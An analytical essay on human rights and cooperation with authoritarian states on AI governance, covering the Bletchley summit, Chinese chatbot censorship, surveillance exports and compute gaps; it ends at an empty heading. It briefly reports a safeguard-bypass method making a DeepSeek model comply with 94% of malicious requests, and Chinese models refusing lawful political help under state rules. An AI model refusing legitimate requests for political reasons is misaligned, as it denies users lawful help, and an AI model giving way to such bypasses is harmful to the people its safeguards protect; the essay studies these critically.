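# Human Rights and Cooperation with Authoritarian States on AI Rules

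## The dilemma and the terms it is argued in

Some dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cross borders. A model from one country could help a terrorist group in another make a biological weapon, or could escape its operators' control with consequences for everyone. Some of the governments whose cooperation would reduce these dangers also imprison their critics and use AI to watch and censor their people. Whether other states should make AI rules with such governments, and on what terms, became a practical question in 2023, when the United Kingdom invited China to the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

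### The invitation to Bletchley Park

James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, said in September that the government had invited China to its AI summit because Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it shut out one of the leading nations in the field, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. Ministers repeated this almost word for word in a written answer to the UK Parliament in October, and mentioned biological and cyber-attacks as the kind of misuse they feared.

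Liz Truss, who had been prime minister for 49 days the year before, wrote to her successor Rishi Sunak on 26 October and asked him to withdraw China's invitation to the summit. In the letter, which City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes at length, she wrote that the Chinese state had used technology "to aid its oppression of millions" and saw AI as "a means of state control". She also argued that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, given its attitude to international law. Truss wanted Britain to work with its allies instead, as Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) recounts.

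People who worried about Chinese repression took both sides in the row over Sunak's invitation to China. Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, quoted two Conservative critics of Beijing. Iain Duncan Smith thought that engagement "only makes us look weak". Bob Seely called the invitation "broadly good news", although he also feared that bad rulers would use AI to detect dissent before it happened and so make opposition impossible.

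Jonathan Berry, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, defended the invitation in City A.M.'s *UK minister: Include China in AI summit for ‘safety of species’*. He argued that a world with one Chinese method of making AI safe and another method everywhere else would be unsafe. He said Britain would share innovations only with allies, but the summit was "about ensuring the safety of our species". This is a reason to want China's cooperation, but it answers neither of Truss's complaints, because Camrose said little about whether China would keep its word and nothing about what its police might do with AI in the meantime.

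The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, had made a fuller case for the invitation. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, Garfinkel and Heim drew on a small expert workshop that GovAI had held. They argued that global AI governance would probably fail without China, because unsafe development there could threaten every other state and export controls on advanced chips would probably only delay it. Other venues offered little, because the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies), the G7 and American-led meetings would leave China out by default, and the UN might struggle to make progress. Timing also mattered, because China would more readily adopt rules that it had helped to write, and its own AI policy might soon lose its "plasticity". One workshop attendee disagreed, saying that Chinese participation could make the summit less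 productive. Garfinkel and Heim accepted that other guests might lose enthusiasm and that people would speak less freely with Chinese officials in the room. They suggested that side meetings without China could reduce these problems.

The claim about timing is the hardest to check. According to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Chinese leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley a year later, which fits the idea that early inclusion gave China a stake. But they were still calling for global rules in 2026, which fits equally well with the window having always been wider than workshop participants feared.

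Britain's eventual arrangement resembled the side-meeting idea. Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, joined the first day. For the second, Sunak convened what his government called "like-minded" representatives, and the official participant list left China out. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that the Chinese ministry then announced that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day, though he was absent from the handshakes and group photograph. Britain declined to explain, but Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that it "might not be appropriate" for China to join some sessions. China also did not back the second day's agreement on testing AI models, and its ministry would not say why. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* notes that the hosts of the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, again invited China only to the ministerial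 meeting.

China signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to cooperate in identifying the risks. They took on no specific duties and left each state free to classify risks according to its "national circumstances". The declaration mentions human rights only in general terms and does not use the words "surveillance" or "censorship".

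Sunak told reporters that some people had opposed inviting China and others had said Britain would never get an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong". He was right that Britain could get China to sign. But Truss's prediction was about compliance, and the declaration required so little of China that it could hardly test that prediction.

### Why cooperation may cost something

Everyone can join a declaration of this kind without giving up much. The difficulty grows as cooperation becomes more substantial, because the state whose restraint others want may be using AI to repress people, and a deal may strengthen it.

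There is good evidence for the first half of that sentence in China's case. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, drew on procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and tests of Chinese models. It found that the government was deploying AI in policing, courts and prisons. It also found that the government was paying for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of monitoring communication in those languages.

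The second half of the dilemma is less certain. A deal could strengthen a repressive government in more than one way. It could raise the government's standing. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, points out that Chinese authorities have dismantled the independent groups that might contradict them, so a negotiator who treats Beijing's stated priorities as the concerns of the whole country "risks reinforcing the very system that suppresses those voices". A deal could also pass on techniques useful for censorship. A method that reliably makes a model refuse to explain how to make nerve gas could, in principle, make it refuse to discuss the Tiananmen killings of 1989. It is unclear how much a censor would gain from outside help, since Chinese firms already do so much on their own.

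Refusing to cooperate also carries risks. If Garfinkel and Heim are right, unsafe AI development in China endangers people everywhere, including those the Chinese state represses. Wang, a human rights researcher, accepts this argument and calls some degree of cooperation "not only desirable but necessary".

### What the main terms mean

An authoritarian state is one whose rulers cannot lose power in free and fair elections. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all signatories at Bletchley, fit this definition. The term describes how rulers hold office, not how they behave. Democracies also harm people with AI, and Ryan and colleagues list racial profiling by predictive-policing software and wrongful debt recovery by automated welfare systems. They see a difference in intent, arguing that harm in democracies is "typically, though not always" a by-product, while harm in China is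 by design. The qualification matters because some of the AI uses criticised in democracies are deliberate policy. Amnesty International (2023), for example, criticised Sunak for promoting AI tools against benefit fraud in the week before the summit.

Human rights are the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two UN covenants that put it into treaty form, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. AI most directly affects the rights to free expression, privacy, assembly and a fair trial, and the equal treatment of minorities.

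Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that worried ministers at Bletchley no longer qualify. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or the permanent loss of human control. Governments have discussed loss of control with some hesitation. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023) describes a speech in which Sunak placed it among the "most unlikely but extreme cases" and granted that some experts think it will never happen.

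AI safety is the term most likely to mislead. Most researchers in the field use it to mean preventing serious accidents, misuse and loss of human control. Chinese officials also use it to mean political stability. Alex Colville of the China Media Project (2025), a group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, examined a national standard that took effect in November 2025. It requires developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, the first of which are violations of "core socialist values". One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. Two offered only assurances about government policy, and the third named some programmes but added official talking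 points. This test is too small to show how Chinese chatbots generally respond, but the answers are what one would expect under the standard.

Ryan and colleagues conclude that safety in China "serves the state rather than the individual". That seems too strong if it means that Chinese officials care about nothing else. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses a framework that two bodies under China's internet regulator issued in September 2025. Its drafters warn that terrorists could learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and they propose "circuit breakers" for systems that escape human control. But the framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer judge that control of political content has driven the binding AI rules. Safety in China therefore covers both these dangers and political control, though political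 control has so far had more legal force.

The meaning of "AI safety" has also changed in the United States. Ryan and colleagues describe how the second Trump administration dropped civil-rights protections from the term and redefined it around freedom from "ideological bias".

### Four degrees of cooperation

Working with China can mean at least four different things, and an objection to one may not apply to another. People on both sides of the Bletchley row wrote as if it were a single thing.

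Talks are the least demanding form of cooperation. The first day of the Bletchley summit was limited to talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety in September 2026, and for now it is also limited to talks. A repressive government mainly gains standing from such talks.

Exchanging safety information means sharing test results, methods or warnings about incidents. In *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's statement from the second day at Bletchley, the participants planned to share the results of their model evaluations with countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so securely. Camrose distinguished between safety, which Britain would discuss with anyone, and innovation, which it would share only with allies. That distinction is hard to maintain when countries exchange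 safety information, because a good test of a dangerous capability also reveals something about how to get it.

A state that signs binding limits accepts duties that others can hold it to, so binding limits call for verification, or checking that the parties comply. Truss's prediction is relevant here because a state that breaks its word does more damage under a treaty that others rely on than after a conversation. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is a binding treaty. Wang (2026) notes in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that China did not sign it when it opened for signature in September 2024.

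Sharing a governing body goes further, because members may vote on budgets, appoint staff and write standards for one another. One Chinese-led body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), was established in Shanghai in July 2026. The particular danger is capture, in which some members gain control of the institution and turn it against its purpose. A government might, without contradicting itself, exchange test results with a state that it would never accept on a governing board.

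### Who argues for what

Four positions recur in the debate.

- Include authoritarian states, because the risk is shared. Sunak's government took this view in 2023, and so does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the danger of losing control of AI and collected Chinese officials' statements in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) as evidence that China wants to coordinate.
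- Build a coalition of democracies first, and leave authoritarian states out at least to begin with. Truss's letter points this way, and the AI company Anthropic holds a related view, that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian regimes, according to Wang's essay on China's AI debate.
- Put human rights first in any forum, whoever attends. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy argued for this in CFR's *The UK AI Summit*, and Amnesty International and more than 100 signatories of a civil-society letter wanted the summit to deal with present harms before speculative ones.
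- Put sovereignty and development first. This is the Chinese government's position in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), and the leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies took a similar line in 2025.

The positions overlap. Sunak wanted China included but did not invite it to the second day. Hickok and Rotenberg asked Britain to ban social scoring and mass surveillance at home, and did not call for China's exclusion. China's position bears directly on membership. In the English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* at ETO AGORA, China claims equal rights to AI for all countries whatever their "social system" and opposes "drawing ideological lines". Trump fits none of the four positions well. In November 2026 he dismissed global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*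 (2026), in the same week that he agreed with Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

### The decisions that follow

A negotiator who thinks that both the shared danger and the repression are real faces a series of decisions, and the early ones narrow the later ones. The first step is to identify the rights that an AI agreement could help or harm. The next is to decide whether the agreement needs authoritarian states at all and, if it does, how to weigh a gain in safety against a harm to rights. Negotiators who go ahead must then decide whether to include human rights in the text, and whether progress on safety should depend on progress elsewhere, such as the release of prisoners.

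The founders of a standing institution would face further choices. They could admit any sovereign state, only states that commit to human rights and democracy, or only states whose AI rules and compliance meet a set standard. They would have to decide what powers a global AI regulator should hold, and which rules on voting, staffing and law would protect it from capture. If it inspects data centres or tracks chips, they would need a way to check compliance without giving governments a new surveillance tool. They would also have to decide who will speak for people whom the participating governments do not represent, including some whom those governments have imprisoned.

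## Identifying which rights an AI agreement could affect

To understand how an agreement could affect people's rights, negotiators first need to know how governments already use AI. Researchers have good evidence on two practices, censorship by Chinese chatbots and facial recognition in Chinese policing. They know less about newer practices, such as the use of language models to monitor minorities. They know very little about how AI agreements affect rights, because there have been few to study.

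### How censorship became part of AI safety in China

China's main regulation for chatbots and similar systems is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. According to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines "national unity and social stability". The paper also cites Article 17, which requires any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before public release. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

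"Core socialist values" are twelve official ideals, including freedom and democracy, but the Communist Party decides what they mean in practice. Companies must apply these values in their software, and the 2025 national standard sets numerical targets. Ryan and colleagues report that developers must discard any source of training data if more than 5% of its material is "illegal or undesirable". The finished model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden topics and fewer than 5% of harmless questions. A set of test questions from Fudan University and a Chinese standards institute classifies "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values. A model that helps with that request could receive a lower safety score on a test that also covers terrorism and obscenity.

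This creates a practical problem for anyone who exchanges safety results with China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how readily 19 models help with propaganda campaigns, found that Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones. For two Chinese labs, this was partly because their systems blocked claims critical of China, including claims that appear in mainstream news and human rights reports. Anyone relying on a single refusal score would have mistaken this censorship for caution.

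### What Chinese models refuse to do

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. No foreign model refused more than 3% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against the Chinese models just being weaker or more likely to refuse questions in general.

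ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, was also the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. This fits the view that the rules cause the refusals, but it is one model, and its academic origins might also explain the difference. Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish causation.

A newer experiment, reported in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), isolates the political element better. It used requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity and varied only the names of the cities and the government. In English, four recent Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of the same requests about a foreign democracy and 29% of those about an invented place. One of them, Kimi, planned a petition in a Canadian city but declined to do so for Chinese cities.

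The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests that only criticised it. So the right to assemble is at stake as well as free expression.

Liu and colleagues found that American models also treated China differently, refusing 23% of requests about it and none about the foreign democracy. When they repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and abroad narrowed by 42 percentage points, partly because the Chinese models deflected more often, for instance by pointing the user to official channels. The gap was still narrower when the researchers counted deflection as a failure to help.

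People in other countries who download a model get the censorship built into it, but not the filtering done by the service around it. Ryan and colleagues tested where the censorship occurs using images of protests, leaders and other sensitive subjects. Alibaba's Qwen model described fewer than 30% of them when accessed through Alibaba's own international cloud. Through an American host, it described 98% when asked in English, 80% in simplified Chinese and 65% in traditional Chinese. Much of the filtering therefore took place in Alibaba's service, but some was probably built into the model. Censorship can also reach foreign models without any Chinese software. Waight (2026) shows that state-coordinated media can enter the training data of models that the state does not regulate and influence them.

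### Surveillance and policing

The best evidence that AI helps a government suppress dissent comes from research on facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China with almost 3 million government procurement contracts (figures from ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*). They found that police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after local unrest.

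The study used weather to test whether police purchases of facial recognition reduced unrest. Simply comparing places with more and less of the technology would be misleading, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Some weather makes protest more likely whatever equipment the police own, and it led to less unrest where the police had accumulated more facial recognition. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, so it is unlikely that high-tech places were calmer for some unrelated reason.

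The suppliers gained too. Two years after its first contract of this kind, a firm was producing about 49% more software, some of it for commercial customers, and firms with such contracts became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues inferred the political motive from the timing of the contracts, because the contracts do not record it. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Their data predate the spread of large language models.

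The evidence on language models concerns plans more than results. Ryan and colleagues describe a state laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing, founded in 2023, that builds models for China's minority languages. Its website describes a future "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would monitor posts, follow trends and give early warning. The state pays because commercial firms have little reason to build models for so few speakers. The laboratory also collects material from countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme, where Uyghur and Tibetan exiles live. This information comes from the laboratory itself, so it is good evidence of intent, but it does not show how well the platform works or whether anyone has gone to prison because of it. Ryan and colleagues call their evidence "necessarily partial", and the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded their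 study. They also report that Beijing is pushing courts to let AI recommend judgments and sentences, which bears on the right to a fair trial.

### What reaches other countries

China also sells surveillance technology abroad. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) counted 1,636 announced deals between 2008 and 2021, of which Chinese companies made 250 and American companies 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and even more so in years of unrest. American exports did not follow this pattern, and neither did China's exports of other advanced technology. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. This suggests that governments bought the systems for repression, although the study did not observe how they used them. The count also leaves out secret sales and does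 not measure the size of the deals.

Chatbots are a newer export. In October 2025 Uganda launched Sunflower, a chatbot for the country's many local languages that the government developed with the nonprofit Sunbird AI. It is built on Alibaba's Qwen 3, according to its developers' paper, *Sunflower* (2025). The China Media Project tested Sunflower in Luganda, asking each question three times. Its answers on Taiwan's history were balanced, but it called China a democracy with Chinese characteristics and avoided criticism of China's human rights record. It also defended the high salaries of Ugandan members of parliament as a reward for hard work.

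That last answer probably did not come from China. The China Media Project notes that Qwen's own answers readily include the public controversy over the salaries, so the softer answer must have entered during the Ugandan adaptation, by design or by accident. Wang's March 2026 analysis cites Sunflower as an example of Chinese information control spreading abroad. Sunflower's answers about China support her point, but its answer about salaries points to a different danger, that a cheap open model lets any government shape what its citizens hear, in languages that few outsiders check.

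### Four ways an agreement could do harm

None of this repression began with an AI agreement, and most of it would continue without one. The question for a negotiator is what an agreement would add. It could lend legitimacy to a repressive government, pass on technology, weaken the place of rights in international rules, or buy silence about abuses. (Monitoring that exists to enforce an agreement could also turn into surveillance, which is a matter for the design of inspections.)

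A government can gain legitimacy by signing an AI agreement alongside democracies. Its media present the signature as approval of how it governs AI, and other governments then find it easier to copy its methods and harder to side with its critics. Beijing's announcement about Wu Zhaohui's attendance at Bletchley suggests that it values this appearance of approval. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, describes a larger effort at the United Nations. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that tied AI to development and national sovereignty, and China and Zambia lead a group of about eighty countries and UN bodies on building AI capacity. Basu argues that this diplomacy helps to legitimise state control of AI, but also finds that developing countries have not endorsed China's vision wholesale. China's pursuit of standing is well documented,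 but the claim that it makes repression worse is not. That claim would be more credible if a government cited an AI agreement to defend its censorship rules, or if another state copied those rules after signing.

Sharing technology affects rights more directly. One side hands over equipment, a model or a method, a company on the other side adapts it, and police or censors use it. Ordinary trade already works like this. The China Media Project records, for example, that Uganda launched a nationwide facial recognition system from the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and that the opposition warned of political surveillance.

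There is no documented case of an exchange of safety research having the same result. It is plausible, though, because Chinese guardrails are cruder than their makers might like. When asked to classify requests, three of the four Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested could tell criticism from organising 95% of the time, yet the Chinese models as a group still refused many requests that were only critical. A more precise method could help a censor apply that distinction to refusals, although it might also let more criticism through. A warning sign would be a shared method appearing in a censorship standard, a police tender or a paper written with a surveillance company. Ryan and colleagues found a link of this last type within China, where researchers at a Minzu University centre wrote about Tibetan-language AI with an engineer from Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras.

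Rights can also drop out of international rules when negotiators leave out a phrase to win a signature and later texts repeat the version that everyone accepted. Campaigners and courts then have less to appeal to. Wang's analysis of Chinese texts shows which rights might be left out. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025 calls for protecting privacy and data security but does not address free expression or access to information. The BRICS leaders' statement of the same year treats digital sovereignty and the right to development as the key to global AI governance. Wang argues that if more states adopted this framework, the rights that AI affects most would be less protected.

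These omissions are well documented, but the claim that they would carry over into a wider agreement is a prediction. The vague wording on rights at Bletchley slightly supports it, though nobody has shown that China's presence was the reason for that wording. Comparing successive drafts would give a clearer answer, especially if they recorded who asked to remove a right.

Silence is the hardest of the four harms to detect. A government comes to value the technology, money or security that cooperation brings, fears losing them if it criticises its partner, and stops speaking about abuses. The China–Africa action plan for 2025 to 2027, which Wang quotes, sets out something close to this bargain, with the African side declaring itself ready to give China "firm support" on its "core interests and major concerns". The plan covers many subjects besides AI, and some of these governments would probably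 have supported Beijing anyway, so it does not show that AI cooperation changed anyone's position. Better evidence would be a country that used to criticise China's treatment of the Uyghurs and stopped after signing an AI agreement, while similar countries that had not signed kept criticising it.

### Democracies under the same test

Democracies also use AI in ways that threaten rights, and their agreements can do the same kinds of harm. The European Union's AI Act is the strictest major AI law, but in IPS's *AI Governance*, Samuel King of CIVICUS, an alliance of civil-society groups, points out its gaps. The law permits limited use of live facial recognition. It bans emotion recognition in schools and workplaces but allows police and immigration authorities to use it, and it exempts national security systems. Migrants and racial minorities bear most of the risk from these exceptions. European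 courts and journalists can challenge such practices openly, a real difference from China, but this does not help a person who has already lost an asylum claim because of a faulty system.

The United States has also weakened rights in international forums. Basu notes that the Trump administration withdrew from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. In early 2026, according to Wang, China and the United States stayed out of a joint declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain. This record suggests that China is not solely to blame for thin international texts.

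American sales to the Gulf monarchies raise the problem of technology transfer most directly. In May 2025, during Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus there, which American companies would help to operate. Such sales can lead to harm by the same steps as Chinese exports. An authoritarian government gains computing power and models, its security services could use them against critics, and the American government has a commercial reason to say little about it. Companies have openly announced earlier sales to Gulf states. Beraja and colleagues reproduce press releases in which an American firm announces a sale to Kuwait and a Chinese firm a sale to Saudi Arabia.

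The export study's data end in 2021, however, and concern finished surveillance products. Chips in a data centre can serve a hospital or a secret police force, so the study cannot show how the Emirati campus will be used. For now, harm from the new Gulf deals is feared but not established. The contracts could offer early signs, particularly whether they limit use by security services and whether anyone outside the two governments can check.

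### What each major power lacks

In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse argues that none of the big powers can be trusted to protect rights in AI on its own. His explanation is that regulation serves human rights only when the regulator meets three conditions at once. It needs governance reach, which is the practical ability to enforce rules on the main developers and users of AI. It needs technological power, meaning that much of the leading development and computing capacity lies within its jurisdiction. It also needs a commitment to rights that limits both the state and the market.

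Each of the three powers meets at most two of these conditions. China has reach and technological power, but its laws protect people's data mainly from companies and other citizens, and there is no independent oversight of the state's own access. The United States has the most technological power, but its rules are weak and fragmented, and it has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The European Union has the strongest commitment to rights, but American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Risse adds that the United States also has serious deficits in its commitment to rights.

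Risse calls this a trilemma, though by his own account the three conditions are compatible and each power could in principle reform. His argument about China is more useful to a negotiator. Where a government has reach and technology but no commitment to rights, he writes, regulation becomes "a force multiplier for repression". An agreement that made Chinese regulators more effective could therefore make the people they regulate safer from an engineered pandemic but also easier to censor.

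Risse still wants international commitments. He proposes mandatory reporting of serious AI failures, a fund to help poorer countries govern AI, and bans on a few practices, including exporting AI for mass surveillance. The export ban addresses the best-documented harm. The trade figures show that it would constrain American sellers as well as Chinese ones, which makes it fairer but probably harder to agree on.

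### China's reply

The Chinese government denies that outsiders should judge its use of AI by their own idea of rights. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* claims equal rights to AI for all countries and, in a passage Wang quotes, calls for "respecting other countries' sovereignty" and "strictly abiding by their laws". In an October 2025 article, a Chinese consul general in Russia accused some Western countries of using their technological monopolies to build a "moat" around themselves. On this view, the main injustice in AI is that poor countries lack it, and lectures about censorship distract from that or help keep them behind.

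The argument about development has some force. Economic and social rights are human rights too. Sunbird's chief executive said big technology companies would not cover Uganda's languages because they were "not economically viable", and a free Chinese model made Sunflower possible. Risse, too, gives the Chinese government "enormous credit" for lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. Western governments are also selective about rights. China has ratified the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights but not the one on civil and political rights, and the United States has done the reverse.

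China's conduct does not always match its argument, even on economic rights. Ryan and colleagues found that Chinese fishing fleets use AI to locate fish in the waters of poorer countries, where local fishers already complain of depleted stocks. One company says all its tuna vessels use such a system, and it owns a ship that was implicated in a fishing violation off Vanuatu in 2024.

The appeal to sovereignty is weaker than the appeal to development. Human rights are claims that people hold against their own governments, so a rule that lets each government judge itself defeats most of their purpose. Development does not require such a rule either. Uganda could have had a Luganda chatbot that gave frank answers about its members of parliament, and a Tibetan-language model could help people read and study without reporting on what they write.

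## Deciding whether authoritarian states must be included

A coalition of democracies can make rules for its own companies, police and armies without the agreement of other states. Whether those rules are enough depends on which governments can cause or prevent the danger in question, and on how long states outside the coalition would remain unable to build the same systems.

### Which states can cause each danger

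The danger of losing control of an AI system arises first with the most capable systems, which American companies train as of late 2026. The United States could therefore do more about this danger in the near term than any other government by regulating its own companies. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls China second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. If AI systems become hard to control above a certain level of capability, Chinese companies will probably reach that level later than American ones, but the coalition's rules will not bind them when they do.

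Other authoritarian states matter less here. Amodei notes that some have large data centres, often built by companies from democracies, that can run frontier models but cannot produce better ones. He worries that such a government might seize a data centre and use the AI inside it. That concern applies more to the Gulf monarchies than to Russia.

Preventing misuse of open-weight models involves more governments. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a copy and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. One careless release can enable misuse anywhere, so protection depends on the country with the weakest rules. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on two scenarios for AI leadership, gives evidence that Chinese safeguards are weak. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for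 help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the US government's testing centre used a common method of bypassing safeguards on one of DeepSeek's models, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic competes with these labs, but it did not run this test.

Military escalation takes at least two sides, so a coalition that contains only one of them cannot prevent it. States with nuclear weapons matter most, so Russia belongs in any talks on escalation even though it trails in frontier AI. Amodei fears that powerful AI could locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. A government that expected this might put its forces on higher alert, regardless of what the democracies had agreed among themselves.

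Preventing domestic harms, such as mass surveillance or unfair automated decisions, depends on each government's own conduct. Democracies can restrain their police without China signing an agreement, and its signature alone would not restrain the Chinese police. Trade in surveillance technology is the exception. Even there, the United States and China do not control the whole trade, since their companies accounted for under a third of the deals that Beraja and colleagues counted.

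### Where the computing power is

Companies need advanced chips to train and run AI models, so researchers use chips as a rough measure of who can build frontier AI. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. The gap in new production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia. David Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei's output in 2026 will be 1% to 2% of the American total. Wang's ratio is probably smaller because it covers existing capacity, which in China includes many foreign chips.

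In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared two of the largest data centre sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power capacity of each building on Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. They then worked out which chips Huawei could have installed by the time each building opened. They estimated that the campus has computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for such comparisons. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

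Cottier and Bye's estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Horinger is also only one site, though Cottier and Bye found just two others in China likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still only about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

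Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these ratios suggest. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. In testimony to a congressional committee, Yusuf Mahmood cited an Epoch AI finding that Chinese models had lagged by seven months on average since 2023. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives a lag of "several months or more".

Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to Chinese talent and to several ways around American restrictions. Chinese labs use smuggled chips, rent American chips in data centres abroad, and practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. China's remote access to foreign data centres will amount to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026).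 The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger.

*AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the American government and AI labs moved against smuggling, foreign chip rentals and distillation at the same time in November 2026. It puts the American lead at nine months, up from an earlier range of three to six months. The new measures are weeks old, and the forecast for rented chips predates them, so it is too early to know how much they will extend that lead.

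### How long exclusion could work

Huawei will probably not match Nvidia by 2030, as Somala and Bye argue, because export controls restrict the main ways it could expand. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

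But a coalition that wants to keep a dangerous capability out of other hands needs to forecast when others will reach it, rather than how far behind the frontier they will be. The skill a model needs to help someone build a biological weapon stays roughly fixed as the frontier advances. China could remain nine months behind the United States indefinitely and still reach that level nine months after the first American model did. So could anyone able to download a Chinese open-weight model, unless Chinese labs stop publishing their best models.

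CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* takes this view of the longer term, predicting that China will reach advanced AI "probably within a handful of years" and recommending rules that apply whoever is in power. American policy could help China get there sooner. According to CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Yew and Wen (2026) explain in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* that China's huge expansion of electricity supply could also help narrow the gap, though power is of little use to an AI lab without chips.

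So exclusion may give years of general advantage, but only months before China reaches any particular capability. Whether months are enough depends on what defenders can do in that time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025. A head start of a few months is therefore very useful in cybersecurity. It is less useful against an engineered disease because, as Amodei points out, a pathogen spreads by itself, while governments have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment for very many people.

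### The case for a coalition of democracies

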